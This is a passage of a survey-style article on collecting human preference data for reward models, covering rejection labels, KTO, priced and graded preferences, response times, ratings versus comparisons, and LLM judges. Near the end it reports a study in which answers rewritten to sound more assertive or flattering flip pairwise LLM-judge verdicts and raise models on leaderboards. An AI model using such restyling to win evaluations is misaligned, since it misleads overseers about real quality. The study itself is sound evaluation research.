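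| Scores of A and B | A chosen | B chosen | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| −2 and −3 | 11% | 4% | 84% |

A is still 2.7 times as likely as B to win, but the share of rejections shows how good the pair is. A positive score means that evaluators would accept the response more often than they would reject it if it were the only one offered. The standard can differ between prompts, since people may tolerate a small error in a story but not in a factual answer.

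Rho and Lee used this model to test best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N responses and outputs the one with the highest score. Going from 1 response to 32 raised the average quality of the output, but the number of unacceptable responses that the model scored above zero rose from 104 to 210. On a hard prompt, nearly all responses are bad, and each extra one is another chance for an error to lift a bad response's score above zero. The researchers then raised the cutoff with the number of samples, generated responses in two batches of 16, and stopped if one passed. False acceptances fell to 63, with only a slight loss in average quality. The test was small and artificial. A 270-million-parameter model wrote film reviews, and a sentiment classifier with added random noise stood in for human evaluators. The simulated choices followed the researchers' own formula, so the experiment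 doesn't show how well that formula describes people.

Evaluators use a "both are bad" button when they have one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that in a large set of votes between pairs of chatbot answers, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. The share of "both are bad" votes rose over time. Changes in prompts, models and the interface explain part of the rise, and the study attributes the rest to voters' rising standards. If that is right, a cutoff fitted to old votes would let through answers that people now reject.

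Engineers can easily lose this information. According to Rho and Lee, the makers of the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset let annotators indicate that neither response was valid, but removed those examples before training. Even partial removal distorts the zero point. Under Rho and Lee's model, dropping half of the rejections raises every score by ln 2, or about 0.69, so some unacceptable responses move above zero. Counting a rejection as a draw also loses the information. Public chatbot rankings move the two models' ratings closer together after a draw, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes, so two terrible answers would have the same effect as two excellent ones.

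Another remedy is to compare everything with a standard reference option. As *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, fixing the score of one item sets the level of the rest, but the reference may be poor. For a decision about whether to act, the most useful reference is what would happen without the action. If evaluators compare a draft answer with a polite refusal to the same prompt, a higher score for the draft means answering is better than refusing. The system then doesn't need an absolute standard, because it only has to choose between the two. But each prompt needs its own reference, and a refusal that suits a dangerous request is a poor reply to an ordinary one.

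### Good and bad labels

People can also label single responses as good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a way to train a policy directly on such labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO's implied reward for a response is r = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which is positive if training has made the response more likely. The losses are

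good response: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

bad response: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad examples count, and z₀ is the average implied reward of the policy's own responses. Training pushes the implied reward r of good responses above this average and that of bad responses below it. An example has the largest effect on training when r is close to z₀, and almost none when r is far from it in either direction. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, the pairs that the model gets badly wrong have the largest effect.

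KTO matched or exceeded DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts the approach to diffusion language models, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. For the comparison with DPO, however, Ethayarajh and colleagues made the labels by splitting up pairs, counting the chosen response as good and the rejected one as bad. By this rule, the smaller overdose would count as a good answer. The result shows that training on single labels can work well, but it is weak evidence that it helps to know whether a response is acceptable.

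Real good/bad labels contain information about whether a response is good enough, but training a policy on them with KTO doesn't produce a usable cutoff. KTO's reference point, z₀, follows the policy's average and has no fixed link to what people find acceptable. The policy's probabilities also have to add up to one, so making bad answers less likely makes other responses more likely, which helps only if those include a good answer or a suitable refusal. Engineers could use the same labels to train a separate classifier that decides whether to release a particular response.

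A few calibrated ratings could also be added to a reward model that has learned from comparisons. Engineers would ask people whether a sample of responses is acceptable, then fit

P(acceptable) = σ(a × r + b)

where a adjusts the scale and b sets the zero point. A single value of b is enough only if scores mean the same thing on every prompt, which comparisons within prompts can't guarantee. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would help, because shifting the scores for one prompt would then change the predicted choices. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons made reward models considerably better, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. If they linked all the prompts, only one constant would remain for the ratings to determine, although engineers would have to collect new ratings as people's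 standards changed.

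## How much better one option is

Suppose a hundred evaluators compare two pairs of responses. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives sound medical advice and the other gives dangerous advice. In both pairs, 99 evaluators choose the better response. The Bradley–Terry model calculates score gaps from how often evaluators disagree, so it gives both improvements the same gap of ln 99, or about 4.6. Whitfill and Slocum use two cases like these in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) to argue that choice frequencies can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters.

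A high win rate shows that a difference is easy to see. If 95% of evaluators notice a spelling mistake but only 70% have the training to recognise bad medical advice, the log-odds gaps are 2.9 for the spelling and 0.8 for the advice.

Thurstone saw part of this problem. *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* notes that equal win rates can correspond to unequal distances when some things are more ambiguous than others. Correcting for this gives a better scale of how good things seem, but it still doesn't show how much an improvement is worth. In 1958, the economist Gérard Debreu took a more abstract approach and found conditions under which choice probabilities rise with the difference between two utilities (Ryan 2015, *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*). If those conditions hold, a scale fits the choices, but equal distances on it may not be equally important.

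Most pairs in preference data for language models are judged only once, so they have no measured win rate. The gap the network learns for a medical correction therefore depends partly on which other pairs it treats as similar.

The size of the gap matters because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives the better response half the time on both prompts, and the penalty β is 4.6. With a gap of 4.6 on each prompt, the best policy gives the better response 73% of the time on both. If the gap on the medical prompt were ten times as large, the best policy would give the sound advice more than 99.99% of the time.

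### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons of responses can't always identify the best model. They start from a developer's preferences over whole language models. The developer can rank any two models, the rankings are transitive and continuous, and mixing two models with the same third one doesn't reverse their order. These assumptions imply that the value of a model π is a sum over prompts x and responses y:

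value of π = Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y)

The reward r includes how much the prompt matters to the developer. One response to a prompt is better than another if substituting it improves the model, with everything else unchanged. The proof then goes as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Engineers can build only two models. Model 1 gives better medical advice, Model 2 spells better in an answer about gardening, and they are otherwise identical.
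2. A clinic and a gardening magazine agree about which answer to each prompt is better. The clinic values the medical improvement at 10 and the spelling at 1, so it prefers Model 1. The magazine values them at 1 and 10, so it prefers Model 2.
3. The clinic and the magazine give the same verdict on any two answers to the same prompt. Their datasets are identical, however many comparisons they make.
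4. The training algorithm receives only the dataset and the list of possible models, so it chooses the same model for both.
5. Either the clinic or the magazine gets the model it likes less. No algorithm can therefore guarantee the preferred model from such data.

The argument applies to DPO as well as RLHF because it doesn't depend on how the algorithm uses the comparisons. It also doesn't depend on the missing zero point, because both models answer every prompt.

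The proof requires a conflict between the prompts. If engineers could build a model with good medical advice and good spelling, both customers would want it. To check whether such conflicts occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The theorem also only rules out a guarantee for every possible preference. An engineer who already knows that the customer is a clinic can give medical prompts more weight, although that knowledge doesn't come from the comparisons.

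Another assumption is that evaluators only compare answers to the same prompt. Asking them to choose between gambles would distinguish the two customers. The clinic would prefer a 20% chance of correcting the medical advice to the certainty of correcting the spelling (0.2 × 10 = 2, against 1), and the magazine would not. Such choices are the classical way to measure utility, and they reveal the relative sizes of gaps even though each choice only shows which option is better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for agents that act over many steps.

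### What evaluators' mistakes reveal

The proof also assumes that the evaluator's verdicts always match their preferences. Real evaluators make mistakes, and if they make fewer when more is at stake, the error rates for the clinic and the magazine would differ, and so would the datasets.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if evaluators follow the Bradley–Terry formula and judge every pair of behaviours an unlimited number of times, the win rates determine exactly how much better one behaviour is than another. If evaluators instead always choose the better behaviour, their choices determine only the order.

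Knox and colleagues give an example in which knowing the order of outcomes isn't enough to choose an action. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is more than 10. A perfect evaluator prefers the win to the safe result, and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is 1 or 100. Bradley–Terry noise would help, because errors become rarer as the win grows. An evaluator wrongly prefers the safe result to the win about once in 8,100 judgments if the win is 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is 11. An engineer would therefore need many thousands of judgments of the same pair to tell whether the agent should gamble.

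Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. The noise also has to work the same way on every prompt, because doubling evaluators' care on one prompt has the same effect on win rates as doubling the gap between the options. The reply to the theorem therefore works only if evaluators make fewer errors when the difference matters more, and the typo and medical advice examples give reason to doubt that.

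### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measure how much better one response is by asking labellers to choose the better of two and enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Five labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than only choosing the better response.

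One labeller gave a price of 6.34 (in the study's adjusted units) for a proper answer to a question about data structures instead of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The price was 0.13 for another pair, in which both responses explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was more formal and informative.

The reward model then fits the prices directly. If w is the price, the loss is

loss = (r_better − r_worse − w)²

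The Bradley–Terry loss always rewards a wider gap, but this one is lowest when the gap equals the price. If two pairs start with equal scores, one priced at 10 pulls ten times as hard as one priced at 1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with complete data, and if a dollar is always worth the same to the labeller, this method finds the preferred model. For their experiments they used a version of DPO with the same squared error, and compared it with ordinary DPO:

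| Test | Choices only | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the model that the labeller preferred, 401 cases | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, in the 48 cases where the methods disagreed | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Favoured the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows are the closest test of the theorem. Labellers judged responses to three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts. Choices alone did fairly well, and the two methods agreed in 353 of the 401 cases. But the researchers had piloted several set-ups and expanded the one with promising results, so the difference between the methods may be somewhat inflated.

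The other rows come from actually training a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Both versions scored close to 50% on ordinary pairs, and both lost to GPT-4 more than nine times out of ten. Changing the penalty β made a large difference. At one setting, the choice-trained model scored 50% on ordinary pairs and the price-trained model scored 65%, while at another both scored 34%. The price-trained model did better when one response had more substance, scoring 47.2% against 44.8%, and worse when the responses differed in style, scoring 55.6% against 66.7%. The researchers wanted this trade-off, but there is little evidence for it in a usable chatbot.

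There are also reasons to question the prices. Labellers did not actually pay them, and Whitfill and Slocum rely on earlier findings that people state roughly what they would really pay. Labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a separate set of pairs. To combine their answers, the researchers divided each person's prices by their standard deviation. This removes differences in how freely people spend, but also any real differences in how much they care.

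The prices did contain information that ordinary DPO had missed. On unseen pairs, the price-trained model's gaps predicted prices with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO's. The researchers also observe that the prices are more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution, and treat this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This argument is weak because Bradley–Terry makes an assumption about repeated judgments of the same pair and allows any distribution of gaps across different pairs.

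### Slightly better, better, significantly better

A cheaper approach is to let evaluators grade their preference. Engineers then have to decide what the grades do in training. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common methods:

| Grade | Margin subtracted from the gap (Llama 2) | Weight of the pair (HelpSteer2) | Target win rate ("soft label") |
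|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 85% |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 65% |

A margin makes a pair influence training for longer, and a weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times. A target win rate of 95% pulls the gap between the two rewards towards ln 19, or 2.9, and a target of 75% pulls it towards 1.1. None of these methods models how people choose a grade, so engineers pick the margins, weights and target rates by hand.

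Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data, together with the reward model. They assume that the evaluator perceives a noisy version of the score gap and gives the grade whose range contains it. Suppose "slightly better" starts at 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "significantly better" at 3. If the true gap is 2, the chance of at least "slightly better" is σ(2 − 0.5), or 82%. The chance of at least "better" is σ(2 − 1.5), or 62%, and the chance of "significantly better" is σ(2 − 3), or 27%. The evaluator says "slightly better" 20% of the time, "better" 35% and "significantly better" 27%, and in the remaining 18% calls the responses equal or prefers the other one.

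Grading how much better a response is can separate the typo from the medical error even if evaluators all agree which response is better in each case, as long as they give the two cases different grades. But the top grade has no upper limit, so evaluators may rate a response "significantly better" whether the alternative is rambling or fatal.

The researchers tested the method on two datasets with seven grades, using three language models and two benchmarks. The version that treats preferences in both directions alike had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 comparisons. On 448 unseen pairs, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. For a model trained with margins and given boundaries afterwards, the figures were 16% and 49%.

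In one test, the method made 282 errors where plain Bradley–Terry made 433, and the average score gap in the wrong direction was 0.5 instead of 3.8. The smaller gap matters because a policy can exploit a confident error. Some of the reduction may just reflect smaller scores overall, since the method includes a penalty that keeps the boundaries from growing.

Engineers don't always use the grades they collect. Liu, Pan and colleagues report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) that Meta asked for four grades for Llama 3, merged the top two and discarded the pairs given either of the other two. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose telling evaluators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. The training labels are then 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "the same".

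Adding grades helps because it makes the labels less random. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A. With two grades, the label is 1 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise. With "the same" as a third grade, the label could be 1 with probability 60% and 0.5 with probability 40%. Both average 0.8, as the method requires, but the second varies less. Liu and colleagues generated labels from an existing reward model and trained a small Llama model on them. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7% with two grades, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. On pairs like those in the training data, accuracy hardly changed.

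Defining the strength of a preference by how many people would agree with it makes grades easier to interpret. But an evaluator who follows this definition should give the top grade even when the only difference between two options is an obvious typo, because almost everyone would prefer the corrected version.

### Comparing one preference with another

Evaluators can also compare improvements directly. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing them two preferences and asking which is stronger. The two preferences can come from different prompts, so an evaluator could say that correcting the medical advice is a bigger improvement than correcting the spelling, which the clinic and the magazine had no way to say.

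Comparing the gaps between options can reveal their sizes as well as the order of the options. If the step from A to B is as large as the step from B to C, then the step from A to C is twice as large as either. With enough options separated by small, equal steps, an evaluator could measure any gap without giving a number.

In training, the weaker preference sets a margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(gap of the stronger preference − gap of the weaker preference)

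The algorithm treats the weaker gap as fixed during each update, because otherwise it could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. It also keeps the margin between zero and an upper limit, because training was unstable without the limit. The margin is computed from the model's current scores, so it changes as the model learns.

Chittepu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing what to compare. One paired preferences at random, so strong preferences won more often and had more influence. The other matched every preference with two weaker ones, which gave them all equal influence. They took the answers from the scores in UltraFeedback, a dataset graded by language models, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a version of DPO:

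| Training method | Unseen pairs ranked correctly | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Margins equal to the score differences | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Random pairs of preferences | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Every preference against two weaker ones | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The method that ranked the most pairs correctly did not produce the best responses. The researchers attribute this to it getting more of the weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones. If so, accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to whether a model has learned what matters, because it counts every pair equally.

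In a smaller test, GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons between preferences. Random pairing beat ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time, and margins from the scores beat it 56.9% of the time. No people took part in either experiment, so neither shows how reliably people could make such comparisons. The judge of the win rates was also a reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

### Response time and agreement

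Prices, grades and comparisons between preferences all require an extra answer. Response time doesn't, since software can record it automatically, and people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at random around a steady trend until it reaches a limit. In the version that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, the evidence after time t is

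evidence = (r_A − r_B) × t + random noise

The evaluator chooses A when the evidence reaches ½ and B when it reaches −½. The chance of choosing A is then σ(r_A − r_B), just as in Bradley–Terry. The average evidence at the moment of choice is ½ × (P_A − P_B), where P_A and P_B are the chances of choosing each response. It also equals the score gap times the average time. Therefore

r_A − r_B = (P_A − P_B) / (2 × average time)

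Response time is therefore most useful for lopsided pairs, whose win rates are hard to tell apart. Doubling a gap from 4.6 to 9.2 nearly halves the average response time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices and times in one loss, designed so that small errors in the response-time model don't bias the learned rewards.

The typo is still a problem. An evaluator may spot it in a second and need a minute to check the medical advice, so judging by the times, the spelling would seem to matter more. Reading speed and response length also affect the time.

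*ResponseRank* tries to reduce these distortions by comparing times only within similar groups, for instance the judgments of one person. Within each group, it ranks the preferences from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary preference with a gap of zero at the end. For two preferences with gaps s₁ (faster) and s₂ (slower), the model gives this order the probability

[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] × [e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)]

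Training maximizes the probability of the observed order, which pushes both gaps above zero and makes the faster preference's gap larger than the slower one's. If a group has only one preference, the formula becomes σ(s), the usual Bradley–Terry probability. The method uses only the order, so it works with any sign of strength that can rank preferences within a group.

In simulations, the method matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair of responses, response time worked poorly, perhaps because the workers also spent time grading their preferences and giving reasons. Ranking by stated strength ("slight" or "clear") raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking by how many of the four workers agreed raised it by 3.0 points, and this version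 matched Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer pairs.

Agreement among annotators was the most useful sign of how strong a preference was on real data, even though it can't distinguish an obvious typo from an obvious medical error. The benchmark can't distinguish them either, because it only checks whether the better response gets the higher score. Knowing which verdicts are reliable helps with that, and a verdict that four people share is more likely to be right.

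## Are comparisons easier and more reliable than ratings?

Suppose a robot learning to do a backflip fails its first fifty attempts. An evaluator rating them out of ten might give every attempt a one, and the robot would learn nothing about which failures came closer. But if the evaluator compared two attempts side by side, they could still see that one got further off the ground.

The usual argument for comparisons generalises from cases like this:

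1. People have no stable absolute scale for most of what they judge. Whether an answer deserves a six or an eight depends on what the evaluator expects of the system and which alternatives come to mind.
2. Comparing two options doesn't require such a scale.
3. Comparisons are therefore less noisy than ratings.
4. The reduction in noise outweighs the information that each comparison leaves out.

Ratings also have to be fine enough to register small improvements, or the system gets no reward for making them. But finer ratings are harder to keep consistent, and the same answer might get a 7.2 today and a 6.9 tomorrow. With direct comparisons, a slightly better answer only has to win more often than it loses.

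People's rating scales are unstable, and their comparisons are usually less noisy than their ratings. Whether this gain outweighs the drawbacks of comparisons varies a lot between tasks. Language models can be less reliable when they compare than when they rate.

### How much one label is worth

Rating a hundred responses takes a hundred judgments and orders all 4,950 pairs, provided that no two ratings are equal. An evaluator who never made a mistake would need at least 525 comparisons to guarantee the same result, because there are about 2⁵²⁵ possible orders and, in the worst case, each comparison rules out at most half of those that remain. Ratings on a coarse scale lose some of this advantage because they produce ties. With five grades and twenty responses in each, the ratings order 4,000 pairs and leave 950 tied.

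Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) explain in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that a direct comparison can contain less error than the difference between two ratings if people judge differently when they compare. If people instead compared two items by silently rating each and checking which number was higher, ratings would always be at least as good as comparisons, since ratings can be turned into comparisons but not the reverse.

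To find out how much less error is needed, Shah and colleagues model a rating as an item's true value plus noise with variance σ_c². For comparisons they use Thurstone's model, with noise of variance σ_o² in the difference between the two items. If evaluators spread n ratings evenly over d items, each item gets n/d ratings, and the average for an item has an error variance of

dσ_c²/n

The researchers prove that the best achievable worst-case error from comparisons is also proportional to d/n. Having more items or fewer labels therefore increases the error by the same factor in both formats, and which format is more accurate depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the true values. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion with tighter bounds. The original bounds are too loose to locate the threshold. If true values lie between −1 and 1 and σ_o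 is 1, the upper bound on the error from comparisons is more than 500 million times the lower bound.

A simple case gives a more useful number. Suppose there are many items of nearly equal quality, and evaluators compare all pairs equally often. The gap between two items' average ratings has an error variance of 2dσ_c²/n, twice that of a single average. If each comparison gave a noisy measurement of the gap, the error variance would be about dσ_o²/n. Seeing only who won multiplies this by π/2, or 1.57. The two formats are equally accurate when

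1.57σ_o² = 2σ_c², or σ_o² = 1.27σ_c²

If someone compared two items by silently rating each one, the noise variance of the comparison (σ_o²) would be twice that of a single rating (σ_c²), and ratings would give better estimates from the same number of labels. For comparisons to give better estimates, their variance has to be more than a third lower than this. It has to be lower still if the items are very unequal, because the verdicts are then predictable, or if each comparison takes longer than a rating.

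### People who scored and people who compared

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned people to give numbers or to compare pairs of items, then converted the numbers into comparisons to count errors the same way for both groups. The tasks about slogans and search results had no correct answers, so the error there is the rate at which people disagreed.

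| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product slogans | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
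| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had fewer errors in every task, but the advantage varied widely. It was largest for distances, where a person may have little idea how many miles separate two cities and still know that another pair is further apart. For slogans, it was only two percentage points.

The times are for the whole task, and the comparison version showed the items in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, people making comparisons gave half as many answers, and the time saved per answer was large only for spelling mistakes and distances.

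The researchers then estimated the true values from the answers of five randomly chosen people in each format, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances, from 0.330 to 0.168, and reduced it slightly for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, the squared error was 0.350 for scoring and 0.358 for comparing, a negligible difference given how much the results varied between draws. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks.

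In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts give both ratings and comparisons. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brushwork. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings.

The five experts used the rating scale very differently, even though they had all seen reference paintings for each grade. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were ones or fives ranged from 10% to 81%. When the researchers used the ratings to infer which item in each pair an expert preferred, all five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs. When the experts compared pairs directly, all five agreed on 42.4%. People also use the scale differently when they state prices.

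This improvement took much more expert time. The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7, mainly because each expert judged 612 pairs but only 50 paintings. The ranking from a single expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the full panel's, against 0.79 for a single expert's ratings. But three experts' ratings reached 0.91 and would have taken about an hour and a half in total, against about seven hours for one expert's comparisons. These figures favour the three raters somewhat, because they make up most of the panel they are measured against, and a smaller set of comparisons would have taken less time. Still, the result suggests that when hours are limited, it can be better to hire more raters than to ask one person for comparisons.

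Other studies also differ on whether comparing is faster than rating. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five people took 13.9 seconds to compare abstract works and 25.3 seconds to rate one. For representational works, the times were 7.5 and 29.2 seconds. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions described images, and comparing was not significantly faster. Ratings took only about ten seconds, much of it spent reading. Long chatbot answers are probably similar, because an evaluator has to read both before choosing.

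### The effect of seeing both options

In a comparison, unlike a rating, the evaluator sees a second option and chooses between the two instead of giving a grade. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, separated the effects of these two differences. Professional translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or just said which was better and whether it was much better. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats. The table shows how much they agreed on which translation was better, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

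| Language pair | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Better translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Agreement was highest when translators saw both versions but still assessed each one separately. Picking the better translation improved agreement only a little, although the researchers estimate that it cost about a third less than marking errors.

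Seeing both versions also made the translators more consistent. In the Chinese-to-English test, when two translations contained the same error, translators marked it the same way 67.5% of the time if they saw the two together, and 26.8% if they did not. So some of the reliability that people credit to comparisons comes from seeing another option, which people can also do when giving ratings. But seeing other options can also mislead people by shifting their preferences.

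In an earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate chatbot responses from 1 to 7 and another group compare them in pairs. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs, but that figure makes them look more contradictory than they are. In 45% of the pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in only 14%, though that is still about a third of the pairs where both had a winner. Some of these reversals must reflect ordinary disagreement between people, since different people gave the ratings and the comparisons.

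Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of both responses side by side. In 58% of cases, these disagreed with the ratings given one at a time, so asking for a choice isn't the only reason the formats differ.

The format used for testing can affect which training data look better. The researchers trained reward models on ratings and on comparisons from GPT-3.5, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. They measured how often these beat responses from an older OpenAI model:

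| How people judged the results | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

An engineer who tests only with comparisons would conclude that comparisons are much better training data. The amounts of data also differed, with 46,500 comparisons collected for $600 and 24,600 ratings for $150.

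### Reward models trained on matched data

To test which format trains a better reward model, engineers need both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) built such a dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five annotators rated each of two responses on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. They could not call the two equal.

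The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons can therefore distinguish between responses that get the same score on a five-point scale.

Annotators' agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was 0.49 at first, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings, after the researchers dropped outlying answers and pairs with no clear winner. The higher figure comes mostly from filtering, so it is poor evidence that people find comparisons easier.

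The researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by stated strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then ordinary comparisons | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

A further adjustment raised the best result to 94.1%, the top score on the benchmark in October 2024. Ratings did slightly better than ordinary comparisons, even though the test consists of comparisons. But every pair supplies two ratings and only one comparison, and the gap nearly disappeared once the comparisons included the strength of the preference. Combining ratings and comparisons worked best, probably because each kind of label contains information the other lacks. With good annotators and matched data,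 the choice of format changed the score by at most a point or two.

### Language models as evaluators

The argument from people's unstable rating scales may not apply to a language model, which can judge thousands of responses under identical instructions. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features sway models more when they compare responses or when they score them. They used four judges from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each judge either scored one response from 1 to 7 or chose between two, with a tie allowed. To reduce position bias, they ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results.

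In the first test, responses had to follow three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. The researchers rewrote correct responses to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, without breaking any instruction. They told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the right verdict was always a tie.

The second test used MT-Bench, a collection of open-ended questions with answers from six models. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in one of the same three styles without changing its facts, and checked whether it now won.

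| Judge | Ties, scoring | Ties, comparing | Changed winner, scoring | Changed winner, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, the new style changed about 35% of verdicts from comparisons and 9% of those from scores. The larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones. When two responses are equally good on the stated criterion, a judge that has to compare them seems to rely on some other difference that is easy to detect, such as tone.

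A judge that gave every response the same score would also never change its verdict, so the researchers checked whether scoring could still detect bad responses. They paired a response that followed all three instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Judges usually identified the better response using either scores or comparisons. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, accuracy barely changed for scores but fell sharply for comparisons, especially when that response broke only one or two instructions.

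The same trick can improve a model's position on a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons, while the ranking based on scores changed less.

These results are strong evidence about comparisons on criteria that a judge can check in a single response. They are weaker evidence about subtle differences in quality. The judges also date from 2024 and gave their verdicts without first writing out their reasoning. The MT-Bench test measured only whether verdicts changed, not whether the original verdicts were right.

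Scoring works poorly for some models. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall between scoring and comparison, partly because many models gave every response the same score. When models did vary their scores, scoring could be clearly better. On whether a reply was coherent, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement was 0.35 when scoring and 0.25 when comparing. For essay grading, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a result by Shibata and Miyamura in which a small Llama model's agreement was 0.63 from comparisons and 0.02 from plain scores.

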